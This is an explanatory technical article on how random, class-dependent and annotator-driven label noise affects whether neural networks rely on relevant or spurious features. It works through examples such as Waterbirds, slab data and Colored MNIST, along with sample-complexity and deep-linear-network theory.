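# How label noise during training shapes which features neural networks learn

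## What are relevant features, spurious features and label noise?

Label noise is error in the answers a machine-learning model learns from. A classifier such as a neural network trains on examples, each of which pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a *recorded label*. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs fit those labels. People supply many of the labels. They might name the bird in a photograph, or pick the better of two chatbot answers to train a reward model, which scores answers by how likely people are to prefer them. When people make mistakes, the recorded label differs from the *clean label*, the true answer. Such errors can lower a network's accuracy, and they can also change which properties of the input, or *features*, the network bases its answers on. This second effect is harder to see, because two networks with the same accuracy can depend on different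 features.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to distinguish waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them, and 95% of the landbirds have land.

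The bird's body is the *relevant feature* (also called the core, invariant or causal feature) because it determines the true label in both the training data and new photographs. The background is a *spurious feature* because it usually agrees with the label in the training data but may not elsewhere. The *majority groups* are waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, where the background agrees with the clean label. The *minority groups* are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. A network that used only the background would classify about 95% of the training set correctly.

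Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on these images with *standard training*, which minimises the average loss over all examples without correcting for groups or noise. The literature calls this empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The network's accuracy on new images was 97.3% on average, with each group weighted by its share of the training set, and 60.0% in the worst group.

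Researchers use "spurious" in different senses. In statistics the word marks a correlation that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed the machine-learning literature and found very few papers that rely on a formal causal definition. Researchers call a correlation spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, fails to generalise, would not be used by a human, or does social harm. The tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the moon, so the correlation between them is spurious in the statistical sense, yet it is stable and a model could predict one from the other fairly well. It is not spurious by the definition given for Waterbirds, which depends on whether the agreement can break. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) describes spurious correlations by giving each example a group label made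 up of its class and its spurious attribute, which yields the four groups of Waterbirds.

### Simplicity bias and the slab data

In Waterbirds, the background predicts the label less well than the bird's body does, and nothing prevents a network from using the body. One explanation for why networks still use the background is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of gradient training to use features that need only a simple function, even when harder features predict as well or better. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made this bias measurable with artificial "slab" data in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*.

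Each input in the slab data is a list of numbers, 50 by default. On one coordinate, the first class lies between −1 and −0.1 and the second between 0.1 and 1, so a single threshold separates them. On each of the remaining coordinates, the classes alternate in bands, called slabs. With five slabs, a classifier needs four linear pieces to classify every point correctly. Shah and colleagues define the simplicity of a feature as this minimum number of pieces. Any one coordinate is enough to classify every input correctly, but a rule combining all of them would be the most robust because it would leave the widest margin between the classes.

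The networks used only the easy, linear coordinate. Scrambling it at test time reduced the network's ranking of examples to chance, while scrambling all the other coordinates at once had no effect, even in a version with 249 slab coordinates. Networks could learn the slabs, and reached 100% accuracy on them when the easy coordinate was removed from the data. Shah and colleagues also proved the result for a network with one hidden layer and a simplified version of the data. After training, the weight on the slab coordinate is smaller than the weight on the linear one by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates, and it has hardly moved from its random starting value.

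They then made the easy coordinate unreliable while keeping every label correct. They placed a tenth of the points in the gap between −0.1 and 0.1, where position carries no information about the class, so a threshold on this coordinate could reach only 95% accuracy. The slab coordinates still predicted the class perfectly. Networks scored about 95% on test data and fell to 50% when the easy coordinate was scrambled, so they were still relying on the less accurate predictor. A search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay found no settings that changed this.

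Later work has qualified the 2020 result. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result for linearly separable data and found that networks trained on Waterbirds depend on a low-dimensional projection of the image. This is a weaker finding than dependence on a single feature, because the projection can contain information about the bird's body as well as the background.

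The optimiser also affects which features a network learns. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared gradient descent with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter separately. They proved that, on a slab-like problem with Gaussian clusters, gradient descent learns a straight boundary, while a simplified Adam learns a bent one that uses both informative coordinates. Shah and colleagues had found the bias towards simple features with several optimisers, so Adam probably weakens it rather than removing it. Results on an image task called Dominoes are consistent with this. Each Dominoes image stacks an easy handwritten digit, which agrees with the label 95% of the time, on a harder photograph of a car or truck, which always agrees. Accuracy in the worst group was 0.8% with stochastic gradient descent and 14.2% with Adam.

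So does the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a trained network as the rule $p$ that minimises

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, $N$ the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ the average number of extra bits per label that the rule costs compared with the true probabilities. With few examples the first term dominates and a simple spurious rule wins. With many, the more predictive rule wins, however complex. On coloured digits the predicted switching points correlated at 0.976 with those of real networks. More data is no guarantee of relevant features, though: where a complicated watermark predicted the label better than the digit's shape did, networks with enough data moved on to the watermark. The slab result need not conflict with this account, because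 the data needed to learn a hard feature on its own may be much less than the data needed for it to displace an easy one.

The bias towards simple functions also depends partly on architecture. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reviews work that traces the bias to components such as activation functions, including work by Teney and colleagues, who designed networks that favour complex functions instead.

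### Three kinds of label noise

The *noise rate* $\eta$ is the share of recorded labels that are wrong. Two data sets with the same noise rate can differ in where the errors occur. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) describes the three usual cases.

Under uniform noise, also called symmetric noise, every example is equally likely to be mislabeled. With $K$ classes, the recorded label is the clean one with probability $1-\eta$ and each of the others with probability $\eta/(K-1)$. Under class-dependent noise, the chance of mislabeling depends on the clean label, and a table of probabilities $T_{ij} = P(\text{recorded } j \mid \text{clean } i)$ describes the noise completely. For example, annotators might label a fifth of waterbirds as landbirds but almost never label landbirds as waterbirds.

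With input-dependent noise, the probability of a wrong label varies between examples, even within a class. For instance, a dog in a low-contrast photograph can be mistaken for a black cat because its fur and snout are hard to see. In Waterbirds, this noise would be a problem if an annotator looked at the background instead of the bird. The errors would then be concentrated in the minority groups, and the recorded labels would match the background more often than the clean labels do.

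The pattern of label errors can matter even when the error rate stays the same. Islam and colleagues generated label errors by degrading the inputs, then tested Co-Teaching and DivideMix, two established methods for training on noisy labels. Both methods failed in ways they did not when the errors came from fallible raters at comparable rates.

An image's group depends on its clean label, even when its recorded label is wrong. Flipping 10% of the Waterbirds training labels at random mislabels about 480 images, more than eight times the 56 images of waterbirds on land. A landbird in a forest mislabeled "waterbird" then has the same recorded label and type of background as those 56 images, but it still belongs to a majority group.

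Label errors can also be permanent or temporary. A wrong label in a data set stays wrong throughout training, and the network can fit it by *memorisation*, using details peculiar to that example. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies an algorithm that deliberately flips a few labels, chosen again at random at each step, so that no single error persists.

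### Noise in the labels and noise in the inputs

Huang and colleagues work in what they call a low signal-to-noise regime, and the phrase has nothing to do with flipped labels. It comes from a model of the inputs that *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) also uses. Each input has two patches. One is $y\mu$, a fixed signal vector $\mu$ multiplied by the label $y = \pm 1$; the other is a random vector that is independent of the label. The signal-to-noise ratio is

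$$\frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\sigma_p \sqrt{d}},$$

with $\sigma_p$ the strength of the random patch and $d$ its dimension. Every label can be right while this ratio is low, as with a faint bird in a busy scene.

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han et al., 2025) separates the two quantities, using this ratio for the patches and a separate flip probability for each class. It calls the random patches "spurious features", but unlike the background in Waterbirds, a random patch is unrelated to the label across the data. The network can use it to memorise one example.

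Other theoretical work puts the noise in the outputs instead of the inputs. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017) uses a "teacher", a rule that generates the training answers, and defines the signal-to-noise ratio as $\sigma_w^2/\sigma_\epsilon^2$, the variance of the teacher's weights over the variance of the error in its answers. Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*, also add noise only to the teacher's outputs. This is the *signal-to-noise ratio of the labels*, which measures how strongly the recorded labels depend on the relevant features, compared with chance error. Flipping labels lowers this ratio, whereas blurring the photographs lowers the signal-to-noise ratio of the inputs. The two kinds of noise are linked when label noise is input-dependent, because a degraded input then causes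 the wrong label.

### How to find out what a network learned

A network *relies* on a feature if its output depends on the feature. It *represents* a feature if the feature can be read from its internal activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to the output. A network can represent a feature without relying on it, so representation and reliance require different tests.

A shuffle test measures how much a network relies on a feature. The experimenter randomly reassigns that feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its link with the label and leaves the rest of each input unchanged. In *Impact of Label Noise on Learning Complex Features*, a paper mainly about pretraining on noisy labels, Vashisht, Kumar and colleagues (2024) ran the test on slab data after standard training. Accuracy fell to 50.3% when they shuffled the linear coordinate and stayed at 100% when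 they shuffled either of the next two coordinates.

A collapse like that is strong evidence, but unchanged accuracy is weaker evidence because output scores can shift without any of them crossing the decision threshold. Shah and colleagues therefore also compared the raw scores before and after shuffling. The test needs features that can be isolated and swapped, such as coordinates, halves of an image or pasted backgrounds. It also creates combinations that never occurred in training, so part of any drop may occur because the inputs are unfamiliar.

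*Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Measuring it requires no altered inputs, but it does require group labels and clean test labels. If a share $\eta$ of a group's test labels is wrong, a perfect network scores $1-\eta$ on that group. Low worst-group accuracy can have more than one cause. The Waterbirds network of Sagawa and colleagues classified every training image correctly, but its worst-group accuracy on new images was 60.0%. Whatever it used to fit the rare training images therefore often failed on new ones, as one would expect if it had memorised some of them. Worst-group accuracy also depends on the training recipe. It was 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights and 6.7% after a single pass through the data, so a comparison of clean and noisy training has to hold the recipe fixed.

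The usual way to test whether a network represents a feature is with a *linear probe*, a single linear layer trained to predict the feature from the frozen network's activations. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen used probes to predict shape and texture from an untrained image network with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% by chance. After they trained networks on one feature, probes predicted the irrelevant features less accurately but still above chance. A successful probe is therefore no evidence that the network uses the feature. If a probe fails, the activations may still encode the feature in a form that a linear layer cannot extract.

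The gap between the two properties can be very wide. When Vasudeva and colleagues retrained only the last layer of their Dominoes networks on data with balanced groups, worst-group accuracy rose from 0.8% to 71.0%. The activations already contained much of the information needed to recognise the car or truck, but the original last layer had made almost no use of it.

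## Does label noise change which features are worth using?

A trained network may depend on a spurious feature because minority examples are scarce or because the feature is easy to learn. To isolate the effect of label noise, suppose that the training data are unlimited and the predictor can take any form. The best predictor then outputs the true probability of each recorded label given the input, because this minimises average *cross-entropy*, the loss used to train most classifiers. A feature is then worth using if this probability still depends on it among inputs with the same relevant features.

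Whether noise makes a spurious feature worth using depends on where the errors come from. They may be random and unrelated to the input. The recorded label, including its errors, may produce the spurious feature. Or annotators may make mistakes because they look at the spurious feature instead of the relevant one.

### Random flips

In a hypothetical set of bird photographs, the bird's body always identifies the class, and the background agrees with the class 85% of the time. The annotators label the photographs correctly, but a clerical error then flips 25% of the labels at random.

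Write the clean label as $y = \pm 1$ and the recorded label as $\tilde{y}$, and let $z$ be any feature of the photograph, coded as a number. The recorded label equals $y$ with probability $1-\eta$ and $-y$ with probability $\eta$, so

$$E[\tilde{y}z] = (1-\eta)\,E[yz] - \eta\,E[yz] = (1-2\eta)\,E[yz].$$

The factor $1-2\eta$ does not depend on $z$. If the two classes are equally common, label noise therefore multiplies every feature's correlation with the label by this factor, and the ranking of the features doesn't change. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) contains the same calculation for a classifier built from the average input of each class. Random flips multiply the vector that defines this classifier by $1-2\eta$, which changes the vector's length but none of the classifier's decisions.

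With $\eta = 0.25$ the factor is one half. The body's correlation with the label falls from 1 to 0.5, and the background's from 0.7 to 0.35. In terms of accuracy, the body alone now predicts 75% of the recorded labels. The background alone predicts a recorded label correctly if it agrees with the bird and the label is intact, or if it disagrees and the label is flipped, which gives

$$0.85 \times 0.75 + 0.15 \times 0.25 = 0.675,$$

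or 67.5%. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, write the corresponding error as $1-\gamma+(2\gamma-1)\eta$, where $\gamma$ is the spurious feature's agreement with the clean label. They prove that for any noise rate below one half this error is at least as large as that of the best predictor. The body's lead over the background has halved, from 15 percentage points to 7.5, but it has not gone.

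The background is worthless here because the body's errors are pure chance. Otherwise it might help despite being the weaker predictor, since two imperfect predictors often do better together than either does alone. Of the waterbirds photographed on water, 75% have the recorded label "waterbird", and so do 75% of those photographed in a forest, so someone who has seen the bird learns nothing more about the recorded label from the background. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call relevant features with this property *fully informative*. The best predictor gives the class that the body indicates a probability of $1-\eta$, here 0.75, and ignores the background.

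Label noise makes the best predictor less confident but also better defined. Ahuja and colleagues describe a clean data set with one relevant and one spurious feature, where every linear classifier that weights the relevant feature more heavily makes no errors. Scaling up the weights of any such classifier brings its cross-entropy as close to zero as one likes, so the loss alone does not rule out some use of the spurious feature. When labels are randomly flipped, overconfidence increases the loss, and only one pair of weights minimises the cross-entropy, with a weight of exactly zero on the spurious feature.

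The body need not be a perfect guide for the main result to hold. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the clean label of input $x$ is positive, the probability that its recorded label is positive is

$$(1-2\eta)\,p(x) + \eta,$$

a formula that van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, take as their starting point. It pulls every probability towards one half and pushes none across. Some photographs may be so blurred that even with clean labels the best predictor would consult the background. Random flips leave its decisions on those photographs unchanged too. With $K$ classes, the best decisions survive uniform noise up to a rate of $(K-1)/K$, according to *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022).

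Class-dependent noise can change the best decision for ambiguous photographs. If the annotators who record a fifth of waterbirds as landbirds never make the opposite mistake, a photograph that shows a waterbird with probability $p$ is labelled "waterbird" with probability $0.8p$. The best decision therefore changes when $p$ is between 0.5 and 0.625, but stays the same for clear photographs. The ranking of photographs from least to most likely waterbird also stays the same, so this noise moves the decision threshold without making the background a more useful feature. In general, the best decisions on noisy and clean labels coincide exactly when the noise leaves the most likely class unchanged at every input (*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, 2024).

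All of this assumes a flexible predictor. A linear one can fail badly. In an example by Long and Servedio, which van Rooyen and colleagues build on, a straight boundary separates the clean classes perfectly, but randomly flipping labels at any rate above zero reduces a linear classifier to guessing. This happens for a family of standard convex losses, even with unlimited data. These losses heavily penalize a mislabeled point far from the boundary, and a linear model is not flexible enough to reduce that penalty without moving the boundary.

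The failure disappears if the loss is *symmetric*, meaning that the losses for the two possible labels add up to a constant $C$. The expected loss on noisy labels is then $(1-2\eta)$ times the expected loss on clean labels, plus $\eta C$, so the same predictor minimises both, however restricted the model is. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) extends the idea to many classes. Cross-entropy is not symmetric, so a network trained with it relies on its flexibility to avoid the failure.

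### A spurious feature that follows the recorded label

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built the best-known test of spurious features under label noise, Colored MNIST, from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. They gave each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0–4 and 1 for the digits 5–9, then flipped it with probability 0.25. They coloured the image according to this final, noisy label, red for 1 and green for 0, then swapped the colour with a probability of 20% in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

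The preliminary label is the clean label, and the final label is the recorded one. The digit's shape predicts 75% of the recorded labels, just as the bird's body did. The order of the steps matters because the colour is based on the recorded label. The colour predicts 80% of recorded labels in one training environment and 90% in the other, or 85% on average. Where a flip has made the label wrong, the colour usually matches the wrong label, so it agrees with the clean label only 67.5% of the time. The 85% and 67.5% were the other way round in the bird photographs.

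To find the best predictor, it helps to express each feature's evidence as *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the probability that the feature is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. For a predictor that sees only a spurious feature, *Complexity Matters* (2024) derives these log-odds as the output that minimises cross-entropy. Two features can simply be added on this scale if they are independent of each other given the label and the classes are equally common, as follows from a theorem in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023). Colored MNIST meets the first condition because the colouring step uses only the recorded label and ignores the digit. It also comes close enough to meeting the second. So

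$$\text{shape: } \log\frac{0.75}{0.25} = 1.10, \qquad \text{colour: } \log\frac{0.85}{0.15} = 1.73.$$

When shape and colour agree, their log-odds add up to 2.83, so the recorded label matches them with a probability of 94%. They conflict in 32.5% of the training images. In those images, the log-odds favour colour by 0.64, and the recorded label matches the colour 65% of the time. The best predictor therefore always chooses the label that colour indicates, and shape affects only its confidence.

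The same comparison gives a general threshold. If the spurious feature agrees with the recorded label at rate $a$, and the relevant feature determines the clean label, then the spurious feature wins a conflict when

$$\log\frac{a}{1-a} > \log\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad a > 1-\eta.$$

With colour at 85%, the best predictor switches from deciding by shape to deciding by colour when the noise rate reaches 15%. Below that rate, it still gives colour some weight if there is any noise. At 5% noise, for example, shape contributes 2.94 and colour contributes 1.73. Raising the noise rate weakens the evidence from shape but does not change the evidence from colour.

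In regression, the best weights shift gradually from the relevant variable to the spurious one as label noise increases. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example where the target is a relevant variable plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and a spurious variable is the target plus noise of variance 1. The best linear prediction puts a weight of $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on the relevant variable and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on the spurious one. At $\sigma^2 = 10$ these weights are 0.09 and 0.91. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, prove a more general version for many features, in which the relevant features' share of the weight depends on the noise variance of the spurious features, and vice versa. The two shares are equal when the two noise levels are equal.

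Trained networks match the calculation fairly well. Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network on Colored MNIST in the standard way, and it scored 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. Deciding by colour alone would score 10% on the test, and deciding by shape alone would score 75%. A network trained on grey versions of the images scored 73.0% on the test. The first network's 87.4% training accuracy is slightly above the 85% that the best predictor could reach, probably because the network memorised some images.

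When Qiao and Low varied the noise rate under standard training, accuracy in the test environment fell from 97.1% without noise to 77.8% at a noise rate of 10% and 39.5% at 25%. The last figure is well above 17.1%, perhaps partly because they used data from the test environment to help choose training settings, which favours networks that depend less on colour. The figure at 10% is harder to reconcile with the threshold. At that noise rate, the best predictor would still decide by shape and score at least 90%, so the shortfall must come from something other than the statistics of unlimited data.

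Ye and colleagues ran a similar test on photographs. They flipped labels in Waterbirds so that the background matched 95% of the recorded labels at every noise rate, which puts the threshold at 5% noise. They compared a network before and after training on these data, each time retraining its last layer on examples in which background and label were unrelated. With clean labels, training raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. At 6% noise training lowered it, and at 10% the drop was 5.5 points. The noise rate rose in steps of two points, so these results match the 5% threshold only roughly. The test also measures how well the network represents features, not how much it relies on them.

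Whether a feature is worth using depends a lot on where the predictor will be used. In the test environment of Colored MNIST, colour is still informative, but its relation to the label is reversed, and a predictor that used the reversed relation could be right 90% of the time. Standard training has no way to detect the reversal. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* describes a method that uses predictions from shape to learn how colour relates to the label in a new environment, without any labels from it. The method reached 88.1% accuracy in the test environment, more than shape alone can give.

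This kind of noise is an unnatural model of most annotated images, because mislabeling a photograph does not change its background. It fits better where the recorded label has consequences that later show up in the input. For example, if a doctor makes a wrong diagnosis and starts treatment, a later scan may show signs of the treatment, and those signs will match the recorded diagnosis rather than the actual disease.

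### Annotators who follow the spurious feature

In another version of the bird photograph example, the background agrees with the bird 85% of the time and there are no clerical errors. The annotator has a 20% chance of labeling each photograph by its background, and otherwise labels the bird correctly.

Errors occur only in the 15% of photographs where bird and background conflict. A fifth of those are mislabelled, so $0.20 \times 0.15 = 3\%$ of all labels are wrong. That noise rate is low for this literature, but every error makes the label match the background. The background's agreement with the recorded labels therefore rises from 85% to 88%, whereas random flips at the same rate would have lowered it to 82.9%.

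The best predictor of these labels gives the true class a probability of 100% when bird and background agree, and 80% when they conflict. Its probabilities therefore depend on the background, but the class it considers most likely does not. The background would determine that class only if annotators followed the background in more than half of the conflicting images.

Ahuja and colleagues think that spurious features don't affect the labels in most human-labelled data sets, but they make an exception for images where the object is blurred, because people may then rely on the background. Suppose that annotators labelling photographs of birds went by the background in 60% of the blurred photographs and in none of the sharp ones. The best predictor would then use the background when a photograph was blurred and the bird when it was sharp.

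The usual theoretical assumption does not exclude such cases. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) models the noise with a separate flip probability for each input and true class. It assumes that the two probabilities for any input add up to less than 1, which ensures that the labels always carry some signal. An annotator who goes by a watery background can mislabel a landbird but not a waterbird, so one probability is zero and the other is the rate at which annotators follow the background. If that rate is 60%, the assumption holds, but the best prediction of the noisy label for a landbird on water is still "waterbird", which is the wrong class.

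More data would not help. Im and Grigas (2023) prove in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* that when the noise rate can vary freely between inputs, no method can guarantee an error below a floor proportional to the average noise rate. Getting below that floor requires some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data. In the bird photographs, the recorded labels look exactly as they would if they were all correct and a fifth of the waterbirds on land really did count as landbirds, so no quantity of these labels can show whether some are wrong.

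In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) study a similar kind of noise, which they call subgroup-concentrated label noise. They flip labels at a fixed rate in selected groups and leave the other groups clean. If the selected groups are the minority groups of a two-class problem, each flip makes the label match the spurious feature, as would happen if an annotator labeled images by their background. They found that an existing correction method designed for uniform noise degraded substantially under this pattern, even at moderate overall noise rates. The same pattern could arise in human preference data if raters sometimes reward a superficial property of an answer.

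### Comparing error rates

The three examples differ in how the errors divide between data points where the spurious feature agrees with the clean label and data points where it conflicts.

| | Random flips | Colour follows recorded label | Annotators follow background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels overall | 25% | 25% | 3% |
| Wrong labels where the spurious feature agrees with the clean label | 25% | 5.6% | 0% |
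| Wrong labels where it conflicts | 25% | 65.4% | 20% |
| Recorded labels matched by the spurious feature | 67.5% | 85% | 88% |
| Recorded labels matched by the relevant feature | 75% | 75% | 97% |
| Best decision in a conflict | Relevant feature | Spurious feature | Relevant feature |

When a relevant feature determines the clean label, the second and third rows show whether the best predictor uses the spurious feature. If the two error rates are equal, it ignores the spurious feature. If they differ, its output depends partly on that feature, and if more than half of the labels are wrong where the features conflict, it predicts the class that the spurious feature indicates. In the Waterbirds experiment of Ye and colleagues, half of all flipped labels were in the small minority groups. By their formula, most minority-group labels are wrong once the noise rate exceeds 5%, and all are wrong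 at 10%.

More label noise therefore does not always make the best predictor rely more on spurious features. The rate of random flips can rise from zero to just under one half without the best predictor giving the spurious feature any weight. More noise does increase its reliance on the spurious feature when that feature follows the recorded label, or when annotators follow the feature. In the second case, the predictor's decisions change only once annotators follow the feature more than half the time.

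Results on Colored MNIST therefore do not carry over to random annotation errors without further argument. Ahuja and colleagues compared the original data set with a variant in which the digit's shape is fully informative about the label. They tested invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues designed to find features whose relation to the label is stable across environments. It improved on standard training by 50% on the original data set but not at all on the variant. Standard training failed on both. The best predictor for the variant does not need colour, so it cannot explain why standard training failed there. Networks trained on limited data can rely on a spurious feature that is not worth using, and random label flips can make them rely on it more.

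## Which features does training lose first when labels are noisy?

With unlimited data, random label flips leave the ranking of features unchanged. But real training sets are finite, and a network can only learn a feature whose link with the label stands out from chance. Random flips weaken all these links, so the features with the weakest links are the first to be lost. Whether this makes a network rely more on a spurious feature depends on whether the spurious or the relevant feature had the weaker link to begin with.

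### How much data a feature needs

Take a training set of $n$ examples in two equally common classes, with the label and a feature both coded as ±1. The feature's measured correlation with the label is the average of their product. If the true correlation $c$ is small, chance moves this average by about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Random flips at rate $\eta$ multiply the true correlation by $1-2\eta$. They do not reduce the chance error, because a recorded label is still +1 or −1 whether it is right or wrong. The feature therefore stands out by $k$ chance errors when

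$$(1-2\eta)\,|c| > \frac{k}{\sqrt{n}}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad n > \frac{k^2}{(1-2\eta)^2\,c^2}.$$

The data needed to detect a feature grows as $1/(1-2\eta)^2$, where $\eta$ is the noise rate. Compared with clean labels, detection takes about 1.6 times as much data at 10% noise, 6.25 times at 30% and 100 times at 45%. The data needed also grows as $1/c^2$, where $c$ is the feature's correlation with the true label, so a feature with a third of another's correlation needs nine times as much data at any noise rate.

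Suppose a learner has 1,000 bird photographs and can measure 1,000 properties of each that are unrelated to the class, such as the brightness of a single pixel. By chance alone, the largest correlation between any of these properties and the class will typically be about 0.11. The background has a correlation of 0.7 with the class, and webbed feet, which only a few of the photographs show, have a correlation of 0.2. With clean labels, both are clearly above the chance level. Flipping 30% of the labels reduces the correlations to 0.28 and 0.08. The learner can still find the background easily, but it would need almost twice as many photographs to distinguish webbed feet from the unrelated properties.

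In this example, noise hides the feet before the background only because the background was the stronger feature. If the background had been weakly correlated with the label and every photograph had shown the feet, noise would have hidden the background first. Spurious features that follow the recorded label, such as colour in Colored MNIST, are an exception because flips don't weaken their correlation with that label.

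Learning theory has the same factor for whole rules. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains that random flips preserve the expected ordering of candidate rules, so choosing the rule that best fits the labels still works, given enough data. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) uses a bound by Angluin on how much is enough. Up to a constant,

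$$\frac{d \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon\,(1-2\eta)^2}$$

examples bring the error below $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the candidate rules, the largest number of points that they can label in every possible way. A cleverer algorithm cannot remove the factor in general. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a lower bound with the same dependence on $\eta$ for quantum learners, which can do anything an ordinary learner can.

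Noise can be even more harmful when the relevant feature is also the more complex one. In the compression model of Marty and colleagues, a network switches from a simple rule to a complex one once the bits saved in encoding the labels exceed the extra bits needed to describe the complex rule. For the bird photographs with 85% background agreement, predicting from the body instead of the background saves 0.61 bits per clean label. With 30% of labels flipped at random, it saves only 0.061 bits per label, so the network needs ten times as many photographs before it switches to the body. This figure is calculated from the model, not measured.

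### A threshold in deep linear networks

Lampinen and Ganguli calculated when noise completely hides a feature. Their teacher is a linear rule with many inputs and outputs, which could, for example, map measurements of a bird to a long list of its traits. Any such rule is a sum of *modes*, each of which links one pattern across the inputs to one pattern across the outputs with a strength $s$ (its singular value). They set the scale of the Gaussian noise in the teacher's outputs to 1, so $s$ is also the mode's signal-to-noise ratio.

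The student is a linear network with a hidden layer, which gradient descent trains from small starting weights. It learns from the table of correlations between inputs and outputs in the training data. This table is the teacher's rule plus a table of random numbers, and the random numbers have modes of their own. If $A$ is the ratio of outputs to inputs, and both numbers are large, the strengths of the noise modes lie between $1-\sqrt{A}$ and $1+\sqrt{A}$. A teacher mode leaves a trace in the data only if

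$$s > A^{1/4}.$$

The data contain one mode that points in the teacher's direction above this threshold and none below it. This mode separates from the noise, but the noise inflates its strength $\hat{s}$.

The formulas are simplest when there are as many outputs as inputs, so that $A = 1$. The threshold is then 1, and a mode above it appears in the data with strength $\hat{s} = s + 1/s$. Its overlap with the true mode is

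$$1 - \frac{1}{s^2}.$$

The overlap is the product of two alignments, one between the learned and true input patterns and the other between the learned and true output patterns. It is 1 if the student learns the teacher's direction exactly and 0 if the learned direction is unrelated to the teacher's.

The strength in the data also determines when the student learns a mode. A mode of strength $\hat{s}$ starts at some small value $\varepsilon$ and stays near it for a while, then rises steeply at about

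$$t = \frac{\tau}{2\hat{s}} \ln\!\left(\frac{\hat{s}}{\varepsilon} - 1\right),$$

where $\tau$ is one over the learning rate. The student therefore learns strong modes first, whether they come from the teacher or from the noise. This formula assumes that the student's weights already point along the modes in the data. Randomly initialised students lag a little because they must first find these directions.

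The table applies the formulas to a strong and a weak teacher mode, with $\varepsilon = 0.001$, before and after the noise becomes 1.5 times as large.

| | Signal-to-noise ratio | Overlap with true mode | Time learned ($t/\tau$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original noise** | | | |
| Strong mode | 3 | 0.89 | 1.22 |
| Weak mode | 1.2 | 0.31 | 1.87 |
| Strongest noise mode | – | 0 | 1.90 |
| **Noise 1.5 times as large** | | | |
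| Strong mode | 2 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Weak mode | 0.8 | 0 | Never |
| Strongest noise mode | – | 0 | 1.33 |

With the extra noise, the strong mode loses about a sixth of its overlap and the weak mode loses all of it. The student also starts to fit noise earlier, at time 1.33 instead of 1.90. Even at the lower noise level, the student learned the weak mode only slightly before the strongest noise mode, so stopping early enough to avoid the noise would have risked missing the weak mode too.

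More data can offset the extra noise. Once there are more examples than inputs, multiplying the number of examples by $D$ raises every signal-to-noise ratio by $\sqrt{D}$, so offsetting noise that is 1.5 times as large takes 2.25 times as many examples. Lampinen and Ganguli did not study flipped labels, but a flip rate of $\eta$ multiplies a weak feature's signal by $1-2\eta$ and leaves the variance of the labels unchanged. By the same rule, offsetting the flips would take $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as much data, as with a single feature.

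A weak mode can also survive if the network is trained on another task as well. Suppose two tasks each have half as many outputs as inputs and one mode of strength 0.8, with the same input pattern. In networks trained separately on each task, both modes fall below the threshold of 0.84. A single network trained on both tasks has twice as many outputs, which raises the threshold to 1, but the strength of the shared mode rises to $0.8\sqrt{2} = 1.13$. If the two input patterns match only partly, joint training strengthens what they have in common and weakens the mode that distinguishes them, so noise can hide the difference between the tasks while the network still learns their common part.

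This result may not fully carry over to an image classifier, because the theory assumes a linear network, many outputs, and "white" inputs, which vary equally in all directions and are uncorrelated. A binary classifier has only one output. As $A$ approaches zero, the threshold falls to zero and the overlap becomes $s/\sqrt{1+s^2}$. The weak mode's overlap would then fall from 0.77 to 0.62 instead of from 0.31 to 0. With a single binary label, weak features should therefore fade gradually rather than vanish at a sharp cut-off.

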